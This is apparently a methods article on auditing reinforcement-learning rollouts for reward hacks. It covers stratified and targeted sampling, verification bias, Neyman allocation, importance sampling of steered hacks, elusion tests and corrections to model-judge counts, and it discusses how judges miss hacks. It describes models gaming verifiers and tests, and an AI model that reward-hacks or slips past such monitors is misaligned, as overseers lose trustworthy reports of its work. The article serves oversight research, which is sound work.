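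OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later review of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. This time an automatic filter examined every task and the models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken. A parallel review by software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200. OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

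This filter could at least detect weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. But no human reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks, so the engineers' 34.1% is again a lower bound. If 5% of those tasks were also broken, the total would be 37%. OpenAI's "about 30%" reasonably describes what the reviewers found, but it is accurate for the whole benchmark only if the filter missed almost nothing.

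### Verification bias

Medical researchers met this problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests. To learn how many cases of a disease a new test catches, they need a reference test that establishes who is ill. The reference test may be an operation or a biopsy, so doctors order it mostly for patients who tested positive on the new test. Nearly all the ill patients who get the reference test have therefore already tested positive, and the new test seems to catch nearly every case. Begg and Greenes described this as verification bias in 1983 and gave a correction.

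Here the model judge is the new test and the auditor is the reference. In the even split, 18 of the 18.6 hacks that the auditors expect to find are flagged, so the judge appears to catch 97% of hacks when it actually catches 60%. Nearly half of the correct rollouts in the sample are flagged, compared with 4.7% of those in the batch, so the judge's false alarm rate looks much worse than it is. A laboratory that calculated both rates directly from its audit results would overestimate the judge's sensitivity and greatly underestimate its specificity.

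The audit still estimates the judge's precision correctly because the auditors drew the flagged rollouts at random: 6% of the flagged sample are hacks, the same as among all flagged rollouts in the batch. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a guide for medical researchers, predictive values such as precision are unbiased when the decision to verify a patient depends only on the test result. The Begg and Greenes correction uses these values to estimate the total number of hacks. It applies the hack rate among audited flagged rollouts to all flagged rollouts, and the hack rate among audited unflagged rollouts to all unflagged ones. In the example, this gives 120 flagged hacks and 80 unflagged ones, so the judge's capture is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

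The guide adds that predictive values are no longer reliable if other information about the patient influenced the decision. Auditors can easily cause the same problem. Suppose they skim the flagged transcripts and pick the 300 most suspicious, of which 20% turn out to be hacks. The laboratory, believing the draw was random, would estimate that flagged hacks make up 1% of the batch instead of 0.3%. The weights can't correct this error because they account only for the selection that the laboratory recorded.

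The corrected capture is also very uncertain, for the same reason as the hacked share. It is 49% if the auditors find one unflagged hack and 100% if they find none.

### An audit with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs

Another common design tests the verifier on outputs that people already know to be right or wrong. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for a verifier of scientific programs in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. The model under training sees some inputs and outputs of an existing program and must write its own version, which the verifier compares with the original on hidden inputs. Two reviewers who didn't know the verifier's verdicts labelled 200 outputs and, after settling disagreements, judged 100 right and 100 wrong. The verifier had accepted two of the wrong ones and rejected two of the right ones.

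Two of the 100 accepted outputs were therefore wrong, which is a hacked share of 2%. That share applies only if half of all submissions are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, the verifier accepts 18 of them and 98 of the 100 right ones, so 15.5% of accepted outputs (18 of 116) are wrong.

Two errors in 100 are also too few to estimate any rate precisely. The exact 95% interval for the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. The table shows how this range affects the result when the acceptance rate for right outputs is held at 98%.

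| Wrong submissions | Implied hacked share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9% | 0.1% to 3.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% to 6.7% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 2.2% to 39% |

The real conditions were closer to the last row than to the first. The model Qwen3.8-Max passed only 22.8% of the tasks on its first attempt. That figure and the two error rates imply that about 78% of its submissions were wrong and that 6.9% of the accepted ones were hacked, with an interval from 0.8% to 26%. Accepted solutions were later used as training examples, so the difference between 2% and 6.9% matters in practice.

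The 6.9% figure may not hold for real failures, because the wrong outputs in the audit were artificial. A program made them by altering correct outputs, for example by introducing unit errors. Real failures may be easier to catch, since well over half of the runnable programs that the model wrote gave the same output for different hidden inputs. But training might also produce errors unlike any of the alterations.

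In a larger set of 1,200 altered outputs, labelled by the program that made them, the verifier accepted three of 800 wrong ones, or 0.38%. With 90% of submissions wrong, this rate implies a hacked share of 3.3% instead of 15.5%. The researchers had picked eight of the 100 tasks behind both sets as risky, and the pooled rates don't reduce their weight.

### Steering a model towards rare hacks

The same correction applies to outputs that a model could produce but rarely does. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure how often a model would hack while the behaviour was still too rare to count. Instead of waiting for a hack, the researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning for it, choosing openings that tend to lead to one, and let the model continue. This produces far more hacks than normal, so each has to count for less:

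$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i\,\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the opening of attempt *i*, and *hᵢ* is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack. *P* is the probability that the model would write this opening unprompted, and *Q* is the probability that the researchers' method would supply it. If the model would write an opening once in 100,000 attempts and the method supplies it once in 100, a hack that follows it counts as a thousandth of a hack. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and *P*/*Q* serves the same purpose as the design weight 1/π.

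The openings came from a second copy of the model, which the researchers trained to write exploits without any reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its first words led towards exploits but still resembled what the original model might write. The tasks were programming problems with deliberately flawed tests. The researchers could check the estimates by running the model up to 64 times per problem without a supplied opening.

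| Checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. It came within a factor of ten only when hacks were common enough that a few dozen random audits would have found one. The estimate of 140% is possible because the weights in the formula, like those in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, don't have to add up to the right total.

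In theory, the estimator is unbiased as long as the method has some chance of supplying every opening the model might write. But most early hacks began with ordinary reasoning. Of the 56 that EleutherAI examined at checkpoint 15, 62.5% contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The method hardly ever supplied the ordinary openings that led to these hacks. When it did, the weights would have been very large, as with the unflagged rollouts that had a 0.001 chance of selection. A low estimate from this kind of search is therefore not evidence that hacks are rare.

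Changes in the estimate were more useful than its level. The trend over just the first few checkpoints correctly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that the researchers had never trained on exploits, which made the prediction much easier than it would be within one training run. The main experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

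### What to record

A laboratory can calculate the weights only if it keeps certain facts from the time of the audit:

- It should keep a list of every rollout that was eligible, including those that nobody read, with each one's stratum and the judge's score at the time. A newer version of the judge may give different scores, and weights based on those would be wrong.
- The inclusion probability of each audited rollout has to take every route into the sample into account. If a flagged rollout has a 15% chance of selection as a flagged case and a separate 1% chance in a random sample, its combined probability is 15.85%.
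- If auditors skip some of the selected rollouts, the log should show which. When they tend to give up on long transcripts and hacks tend to be long, the completed audits will understate the hacked share.
- Rollouts that auditors read because of an earlier find, such as others on the same prompt, belong in a separate list. Adding the extra hacks to the random sample would inflate the estimate.

If the selection probabilities are missing, the laboratory can sometimes reconstruct them from the counts, such as 300 audited out of 2,000, but only if the auditors chose at random within each group.

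Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, describe an audit that follows most of these rules. Their verifier uses a language model to review each proof eight times and passes the proof only if no review finds an error. They chose 600 proofs for people to check, aiming for equal numbers from four strata defined by how many reviews had found no error. Before seeing any human label, they fixed the verifier, the proofs and the sampling procedure, and they kept each proof's sampling probability. The human judges didn't see the verifier's verdicts, and a third judge settled cases the first found impossible to decide.

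| Reviews finding no error | Share of all proofs | Share of the audit | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (accepted) | 42.3% | 25% | 91.3% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 25% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 | 18.1% | 25% | 22.1% |
| 0 | 31.8% | 25% | 2.8% |

With the weights, Fang and colleagues report that 18.1% of rejected proofs were correct, whereas a simple average of the three rejected groups would give 31%. The difference comes mostly from proofs that failed by a single vote, which are often correct and which the audit deliberately oversampled by a wide margin. Weighting also raises the overall agreement between the verifier and the human judges from about 75% to 85.9%. The hacked share, which they put at 8.7%, depends only on the accepted group, so the unequal sampling of the four groups doesn't distort it.

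## Dividing a fixed budget between targeted and random audits

Weighting gives the laboratory an unbiased estimate of the hacked share from any split of its audits that gives every rollout some chance of selection. But no single split both finds the most hacks and gives the most precise estimate. With 600 audits in the running example, the auditors find 36 hacks on average if they read only flagged rollouts, but about nine if they choose the split that makes the estimate most precise.

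### Finding a hack

Suppose the laboratory wants a single confirmed hack and knows the hacked share in each stratum. If the auditors read *n₁* flagged and *n₂* unflagged rollouts, and we treat the draws as independent, the chance that they find nothing is:

$$P(\text{no hack}) = 0.94^{n_1}\times 0.9979^{n_2}$$

Replacing an unflagged audit with a flagged one multiplies the chance of failure by 0.94/0.9979, a cut of about 6%. All the audits should therefore go to the flagged stratum.

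In practice the laboratory doesn't know these shares and may be wrong about which stratum contains hacks at a higher rate. Auditors can hedge by alternating between flagged rollouts and random draws from the whole batch. If the flags are as good as in the example, 49 flagged audits give a 95% chance of finding a hack, so the auditors need at most 98 audits in total. If the flags are useless, the random draws alone reach the same 95% chance after 598 audits, or 1,196 in total. Either way, alternating at most doubles the number of audits needed, which seems worthwhile to avoid depending on the judge.

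### Estimating the hacked share

For estimation, what matters is how much each stratum adds to the uncertainty. Write *Wⱼ* for a stratum's share of the batch and *Sⱼ* for the standard deviation of its labels, which is √(*pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)) when its hacked share is *pⱼ*. The variance of the stratified estimate is:

$$V = \sum_j \frac{W_j^2 S_j^2}{n_j}$$

One more audit in stratum *j* lowers the variance by about *Wⱼ*²*Sⱼ*²/*nⱼ*². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving an audit there improves the estimate. At the best split the gains are equal, which means that *nⱼ* is proportional to *WⱼSⱼ*:

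$$n_j = n\,\frac{N_j S_j}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

This rule is called Neyman allocation. In the example, size times standard deviation is 2,000 × 0.237 = 475 for the flagged stratum and 38,000 × 0.0458 = 1,742 for the unflagged one, so the flagged stratum gets 21% of the audits, or 129 of 600. That is four times its share of the batch, but most of the audits still go to the unflagged stratum, where hacks are rare, because it is so large.

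| Split of 600 audits (flagged / unflagged) | Hacks found on average | Standard error of the hacked share | Chance of finding an unflagged hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (about 30 / 570) | 3 | 0.29 points | 70% |
| Neyman (129 / 471) | 8.7 | 0.23 points | 63% |
| Equal (300 / 300) | 18.6 | 0.26 points | 47% |
| Flagged only (600 / 0) | 36 | no estimate | 0% |

Targeting helps find hacks far more than it helps estimate their share. Reading only flagged rollouts finds twelve times as many hacks as random sampling, but the best possible split lowers the standard error by only a fifth. That reduction is still useful, since a random sample would need about 970 audits to match it. Uncertainty about the unflagged stratum limits the reduction. Even if the laboratory knew the exact number of flagged hacks and spent all 600 audits on unflagged rollouts, the standard error would be 0.18 points.

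A laboratory that wants both could reasonably choose the equal split, which finds twice as many hacks as Neyman allocation and adds only 0.03 points to the standard error. However, the equal split is more likely than not to find none of the hacks that the judge misses (last column), which are the ones the laboratory knows least about.

The equal split also depends more on the judge's accuracy. If the judge's flags were no better than chance, the hacked share would be 0.5% in both strata. The standard error would then be 0.39 points with the equal split and 0.31 with the Neyman split, compared with 0.29 for a random sample.

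Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations in advance, but rough guesses are good enough. A laboratory that guessed the share of unflagged rollouts that are hacked at a quarter of its true value would read 212 flagged and 388 unflagged rollouts. Its standard error would be 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.23 if it had used the true share.

### What a bad ranking costs

In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measure the gains and losses from targeting audits of outsourced training. A client pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that it did the agreed work. The company keeps a sealed record of every training step, and an auditor repeats some steps from saved checkpoints and compares the results with the record. These checks are automatic, so they take computing time rather than reviewers' time, but the auditor still has to decide which steps to check.

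Xia and colleagues ranked the steps by how unusual their loss changes and parameter updates looked. They sent 80% of the checks to the top 15% of steps and drew the rest at random from the remaining steps. The table shows how many checks a 100-step run needs for at least a 90% chance of selecting a step the company tampered with.

| Tampering | Tampered steps in the top 15 | Checks, uniform sampling | Checks, targeted sampling | Change in audit time |
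|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high at 5 steps | 2 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate too high at 10 steps | 5 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 updates skipped | 0 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

In the first row, ten of the 12 checks go to the top 15 steps, and the chance that they miss both tampered steps there is already below 10%. In the last row, the auditor checks all 15 top steps, finds no tampering, and then needs to check 31 of the other 85.

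The loss in that row is modest because the suspicious group contains only 15 steps. If a laboratory applied the same 80% rule to the running example and the judge had flagged none of the hacks, the auditors would read all 2,000 flagged rollouts without finding a hack. They would need more than 2,500 audits for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with about 600 if they chose rollouts at random.

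Xia and colleagues calculated these budgets knowing which steps were tampered with, but a real auditor wouldn't know whether 12 checks were enough or 46 were necessary. Success in detecting one kind of tampering also doesn't reliably predict success with another. In three longer runs with a larger model, the top group contained nine of 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates. Because the company writes the records that the ranking uses, it could also smooth the numbers so that no tampered step stands out.

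Reducing the number of checks from 37 to 12, a 68% drop, reduced audit time by only 49%, partly because each check has to repeat the steps since the last checkpoint. Human auditors similarly spend a fixed amount of time on each rollout when they need to understand a new task every time.

### Testing the unflagged remainder

Lawyers have a standard check for what a ranking has missed. In a large lawsuit, software may select the documents that look relevant, and people review only those. The lawyers then read a random sample of the rest to estimate elusion, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed population. In the running example, elusion is the hacked share of unflagged rollouts, which is 0.21%.

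Suppose the auditors read 300 random unflagged rollouts and find no hacks. The 95% upper limit on elusion, the share of unflagged rollouts that are hacks, is then 0.99%, so the 38,000 unflagged rollouts could still contain 377 hacks. If the flagged group contains 120 hacks, the judge may have caught only 24% of the total.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, also warn that a selection can miss a large share of the relevant items even when those missed are a tiny fraction of all items. If 1% of all items are relevant, an audit showing that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of all items guarantees only that the selection caught at least half of the relevant ones.

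Showing that the judge catches at least 90% of hacks would take far more reading. With 120 flagged hacks, the laboratory would have to rule out 14 or more unflagged ones, which requires about 7,300 audits that find no hack. A cleverer search can't avoid most of this work if the guarantee has to hold wherever the hacks are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit for showing that fewer than *m* relevant items remain among *N₀* unselected ones requires reading, on average, a number of items proportional to *N₀*/*m* when none remain. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on the previous labels and also has a label for every selected item. A plain random sample achieves the same scaling.

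Legal reviewers often use a sample of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* calls an "odd fixation". The number comes from asking for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence in the worst case, when about half of the documents are relevant. In the running example, where elusion is slightly above 0.2%, 2,399 audits would find about five hacks and have a margin of roughly 0.2 points.

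If a laboratory improves its judge to flag hacks like one found in an elusion test, it can't test the new judge on the same sample, because that sample contains the case that prompted the change. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require fresh labels after any such redesign, even if the designers learned only whether the old version passed.

The auditors also shouldn't know which rollouts the judge flagged, since they may read an unflagged one less carefully. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that if reviewers know or can guess how someone coded a document earlier, there is no limit to the resulting error. The laboratory can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged rollouts in one queue and removing the judge's comments, although auditors then have to find the suspicious step themselves.

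### An audit with two random control groups

Text-to-SQL models turn a question into a database query. The usual verifier runs the query and compares its result with the result of a reference query, so a wrong reference can produce wrong verdicts. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, audited the reference queries for a benchmark of 508 questions.

An AI reviewer examined every answer that a strict set of tests rejected, and it suspected a defective reference on 73 questions. Two database engineers checked all 73. They also checked 40 random questions from the other 130 the reviewer had examined, and 40 from the 305 it had not examined because the tests rejected none of their answers.

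| Group | Questions | Checked | Defective references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 (55%) |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 (7.5%) |

Weighting the groups by their sizes gives a defect rate of 17.5%, or about 89 defective references, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The unweighted rate, 51 out of 153, is 33%. Auditing only the flagged questions would have found 40 defective references, fewer than half the estimated total, and provided no evidence of the rest.

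Three quarters of the variance came from the never-examined group. Its three defects in 40 questions are consistent with a rate from 1.6% to 20.4%, or between 5 and 62 defective questions. Neyman allocation would have moved checks to this group, so that the engineers checked about 33 flagged questions, 47 examined ones and 73 never-examined ones. The standard error would have fallen to about 2.2 points, but the engineers would have found about 33 defects instead of 51.

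Liu and colleagues instead wanted to test whether the flags predicted defects. Before the engineers started, the researchers decided to count the flags as supported if the defect rate among flagged questions was at least 40% and exceeded the rate in the examined group by at least 25 percentage points. The difference was 35 points. Checking every flagged question suited that test, and the never-examined group let them estimate the overall defect rate afterwards.

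The researchers tried to keep the engineers from guessing which group each question came from. They shuffled the questions and left out all model answers, because rejected answers existed only for some groups. The engineers agreed about whether the reference was defective on 94% of the questions. But they worked in the same laboratory as the researchers, and the project lead settled their disagreements.

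The flags also varied in quality. The engineers confirmed 91% of the flags when both passes of the AI reviewer suspected a defect and neither marked the case as borderline, but 28% when both suspected a defect and at least one marked the case as borderline. A future audit could treat these groups as separate strata and sample the near-certain flags more lightly, since almost all of their labels are the same and their standard deviation is therefore small.

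### The chance of a new kind of hack

For someone repairing a verifier, the tenth example of a known trick is worth less than the first example of a new one. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, helps decide whether further searching is likely to turn up something new. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls: after some draws, what is the chance that the next ball has a colour nobody has seen? The estimate is:

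$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of draws and *f₁* is the number of colours seen exactly once. To see why this works, suppose you remove one ball from the sample at random. The probability that no remaining ball shares its colour is *f₁*/*n*, because *f₁* of the *n* balls have a colour that appeared only once. The removed ball stands in for the next draw.

Suppose the auditors find 18 hacks in 300 flagged rollouts and sort them by the trick used. One trick accounts for seven hacks, another for four, two others for two each, and three for one each. The chance that the next flagged hack uses a new trick is about 3/18, or 17%. Because 6% of flagged rollouts are hacks, about one flagged audit in 100 would reveal a new trick. At ten minutes an audit, that is about 17 hours of work per discovery, which the laboratory can compare with the value of fixing another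 hole in the verifier.

A related method by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds remain unseen. Its usual form gives a lower bound of *f₁*²/(2*f₂*), where *f₂* is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In this example, the bound is 9/4, or about two more kinds. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies Chao's approach to individual documents instead of kinds to decide when legal reviewers have found enough of the relevant ones.

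The Good-Turing estimate covers only further draws from the same source. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovery by AI systems, limits it to the current version of the system that generates the samples. An estimate from one checkpoint therefore doesn't cover hacks the model learns later, and one based on flagged hacks doesn't cover kinds that the judge never flags. Auditors also have to leave follow-up audits on the same prompt out of the count. If they counted the other seven hacks on each affected prompt, no kind would appear only once, and the estimate would drop to zero.

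With so few hacks, the estimate is also very rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case squared error at about 0.61/*n*. For 18 hacks, that means a typical error of 18 percentage points, slightly more than the estimate itself. Larger samples reduce the absolute error, but *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the relative error may not shrink to zero. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the auditors have seen every kind of hack.

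### Pilot samples and updated splits

A laboratory can run a small pilot audit, estimate the standard deviations from it and divide the remaining audits accordingly. This is risky when hacks are rare. If the auditors read 100 rollouts from each stratum, there is an 81% chance that the unflagged 100 contain no hacks. The estimated standard deviation for that stratum is then zero, and Neyman allocation sends all 400 remaining audits to the flagged stratum, although the unflagged one needs them most.

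One fix is to add an imaginary hack and an imaginary correct rollout to each pilot sample before calculating the standard deviations. With six hacks in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample, the formula then gives 71 flagged audits and 529 unflagged ones. The auditors have already read 100 flagged rollouts, so they use the remaining 400 audits on the unflagged stratum. The final split of 100 and 500 has a standard error of 0.23 points, about the same as that of the best split.

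Updating can also bias the estimate if the results so far affect how much more the auditors read. Suppose they read 100 unflagged rollouts and continue with another 400 only if they have found a hack. If the laboratory pools everything they read, its estimate of the unflagged hacked share averages 0.07%, a third of the true 0.21%. When the first 100 happen to contain no hacks, the estimate stays at zero. When they happen to contain too many, the additional audits pull the estimate back down. (The pilot with imaginary counts mostly avoids this problem because nearly every plausible result leads to the same split.)

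A general remedy is to calculate a weighted estimate for each round, using that round's inclusion probabilities, and then average these estimates with weights fixed in advance. This works only if every stratum gets some audits in every round. A minimum number of audits per stratum also helps during training, because after the split was last updated, the model may have learned a hack that the judge doesn't flag.

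### Random audits beside targeted ones in taxation

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to find people who underreport their taxes and estimate how much tax goes unreported overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include IRS staff, describes how the agency separates the two tasks. A research programme selected about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling and examined them almost line by line. Other audits target returns that a risk model scores as likely to need a large correction. The IRS uses only the random audits to estimate unreported income tax and to train the risk model.

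Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, and let several methods choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Selection was random for the first two years. After that, each method learned from earlier results, which became available after a year's delay.

| Method | Unreported tax found | Average error of the population estimate (bias) | Spread between runs |
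|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, with higher odds for riskier returns | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Two methods of selecting tax returns to audit used a prediction model to estimate the tax owed on unaudited returns. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted amounts found the most money but gave the most biased estimate. Using about a tenth of the audits on random returns cut the bias by more than half and found only 5% less money.

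The method in the last row sorts returns into groups by predicted amount, gives the riskier groups a higher chance of selection and picks at random within each group. Every return therefore has a known inclusion probability, so the method can use the weighted estimator. It found 3.2 times as much money as random audits, and its estimates had almost no bias but varied 1.7 times as much between runs.

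The mixed method in the third row has the smallest total error, combining bias and spread, at about 10%, compared with 15% for random audits and 25% for risk-weighted draws. Henderson and colleagues still consider it unsuitable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. The same objection applies to a laboratory that publishes a hacked share. A laboratory that only wants to know which of two verifiers is worse might accept some bias to get a less variable estimate.

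Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In this experiment, 53% of them led to a correction of less than $200, compared with 37% of the audits targeted at the highest predicted amounts. Auditing a correct rollout burdens no one in this way, so a laboratory has less reason than a tax authority to cut its random sample.

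## Combining a small human audit with a model judge's verdicts

Besides helping to decide which rollouts people read, the model judge's verdicts can be used in the estimate itself. The judge has rated all 40,000 accepted rollouts, while the auditors label perhaps 600. Where failures are common, using the judge's verdicts can save many human labels. At a hacked share of 0.5%, the oldest method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, gives a far noisier estimate than the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference can improve the estimate slightly at best. Active statistical inference helps more, but only because it also changes which rollouts people read.

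### Correcting the judge's count

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *q* be the share of accepted rollouts that the judge flags, with *t* again its capture and *u* the share of correct rollouts that it flags by mistake. Every flag falls on either a hack or a correct rollout, so:

$$q = tp + u(1-p)$$

Solving for the hacked share gives the same formula that corrected the auditors' own mistakes earlier:

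$$p = \frac{q-u}{t-u}$$

In the running example, the judge flags 60% of the hacks and 4.72% of the correct rollouts. Flagged hacks make up 0.3% of the batch and false alarms make up 4.7%, so the judge flags 5% in total. The formula recovers the hacked share of 0.5% from this 5%.

The corrected hacked share is sensitive to small errors in *u*. If the laboratory estimates *u* at 4.5% instead of 4.72%, the corrected share is 0.9%. If it estimates 5%, the corrected share is zero. In a sample of 600 correct rollouts, 27 false alarms give the 4.5% estimate and 30 give the 5% estimate.

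Suppose the laboratory measures *t* and *u* with 600 random audits. About 597 of the audited rollouts are correct, and the judge flags 28 of those on average. About four times in ten it flags 30 or more, which makes the corrected hacked share negative. The corrected share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Simply dividing the number of hacks in the same 600 audits by 600 would give a standard error of 0.29 points, so the correction has about 30 times the variance. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to measure the judge and ignores the direct evidence of how many hacks the sample contained.

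Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction on a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which happens whenever the raw rate is below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%. That figure comes from three mistakes in 94 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. Replacing negative estimates with zero pushes the average up, because it raises the lowest estimates without lowering those that are too high. In the running example, the rounded estimates would average about 0.9%, nearly twice the true share.

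No correction helps if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With *q* at zero, the formula can't give a positive rate whatever the values of *t* and *u*. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate failed none of them because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A laboratory should therefore use the judge's raw output in its estimates, not a downstream pass-or-fail decision.

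Some newer methods change the question or add assumptions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit by converting the limit into a flagged share. For a limit of 1% in the running example, the converted limit is 4.72% plus 1% of 55.3%, or 5.28%. The batch's flagged share of 5% is below that, but the difference is informative only if the laboratory knows *u* to within 0.28 points, which would take labels on about 22,600 correct rollouts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, under constraints. The constraints help only if they are tight enough. For example, knowing that *u* lies between 4.5% and 5% would still allow any hacked share from 0 to 0.9%.

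### Reusing old measurements of the judge

The Rogan-Gladen correction makes more sense when the labels come from outside the current batch. A laboratory might have 20,000 labelled rollouts from earlier runs, or a test set in which half the outputs are planted hacks. It can't use the share of hacks in those labels to estimate the share in this week's batch, but it can still use the labels to measure *t* and *u*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for this case that includes the uncertainty in both rates, and a rule for dividing the calibration labels between right and wrong outputs.

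This works only if *t* and *u* are the same in the new batch as in the old labels. Suppose the model starts to write longer transcripts and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 4.72% to 5.5%, while the hacked share stays at 0.5%. The judge now flags 5.77% of rollouts. Using the old rates, the laboratory would estimate a hacked share of 1.9% and think that hacking had almost quadrupled.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger shifts than this between models. It measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals *t* − *u* here. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. When both models' scores were corrected with one shared calibration, a comparison could favour the wrong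 model with apparent confidence. The error grows in proportion to 1/(*t* − *u*), so even a small shift can cause a large error when the judge is weak.

Two checkpoints of one training run should differ less than two companies' models do, but training changes the outputs the judge reads and may favour outputs the judge handles badly. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing a calibration between them. For a rare failure, that check requires most of the labels sharing was supposed to save.

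### Adding the judge's measured error to its average

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need *t* or *u*. Let *vᵢ* be 1 if the judge flags rollout *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *yᵢ* be the auditor's label, 1 for a hack. With *n* random audits from a batch of *N*, the estimate is:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audited}} (y_i - v_i)$$

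The first term is the share of the whole batch that the judge flagged, 5%. The second is the average human correction to the judge's verdicts. A random sample of 600 contains on average 28.2 false alarms, each counting −1, and 1.2 hacks that the judge missed, each counting +1. These sum to −27, or −4.5% of 600, and adding this to 5% gives 0.5%.

The estimate is unbiased for any judge, provided that the audited rollouts are a random sample of the batch and the auditors label them correctly. But the judge's false alarms make it noisier. Each additional false alarm in the sample shifts the estimate by 0.17 points, and the number of false alarms typically varies by about five from sample to sample. The standard error is 0.88 points, and the variance is about nine times that of a random audit that ignores the judge.

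The usual remedy is to give the judge less weight. Write *v̄* for the flagged share, in the whole batch or among the audited rollouts:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\,(\bar v_{\text{all}} - \bar v_{\text{audited}})$$

With λ = 0 this is the plain random audit, and with λ = 1 it is the estimate above. If the sample contains more flagged rollouts than expected, it probably also contains slightly too many hacks, so the second term lowers the estimate. The best λ is the difference between the hack rates of flagged and unflagged rollouts. In the running example these rates are 6% and 0.21%, so the best λ is 0.058. If 36 of the 600 audited rollouts are flagged instead of the expected 30, the estimate falls by 0.058 percentage points.

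With this weight, the variance is 3.2% lower than that of a plain random audit, so 600 audits give the same precision as 620 plain random ones. With any weight above 0.116, using the judge's verdicts increases the variance instead.

A better formula wouldn't change this result much. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that for random audits and a yes-or-no verdict, the best-weighted version reaches the lowest variance that any regular estimator can have in large samples. They also prove that even the full-weight version has a lower large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, as it does here. A graded score from the judge raises the possible saving slightly, from 3.2% to 4.5% with the four bands of invented judge scores used earlier to compare thresholds.

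The laboratory also has to estimate λ. A random sample of 600 contains about 30 flagged rollouts, and in roughly one audit in six none of them is a hack, which would lead the laboratory to give the judge no weight. Taking λ from earlier audits is safer, because any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased and a slightly wrong one adds little variance.

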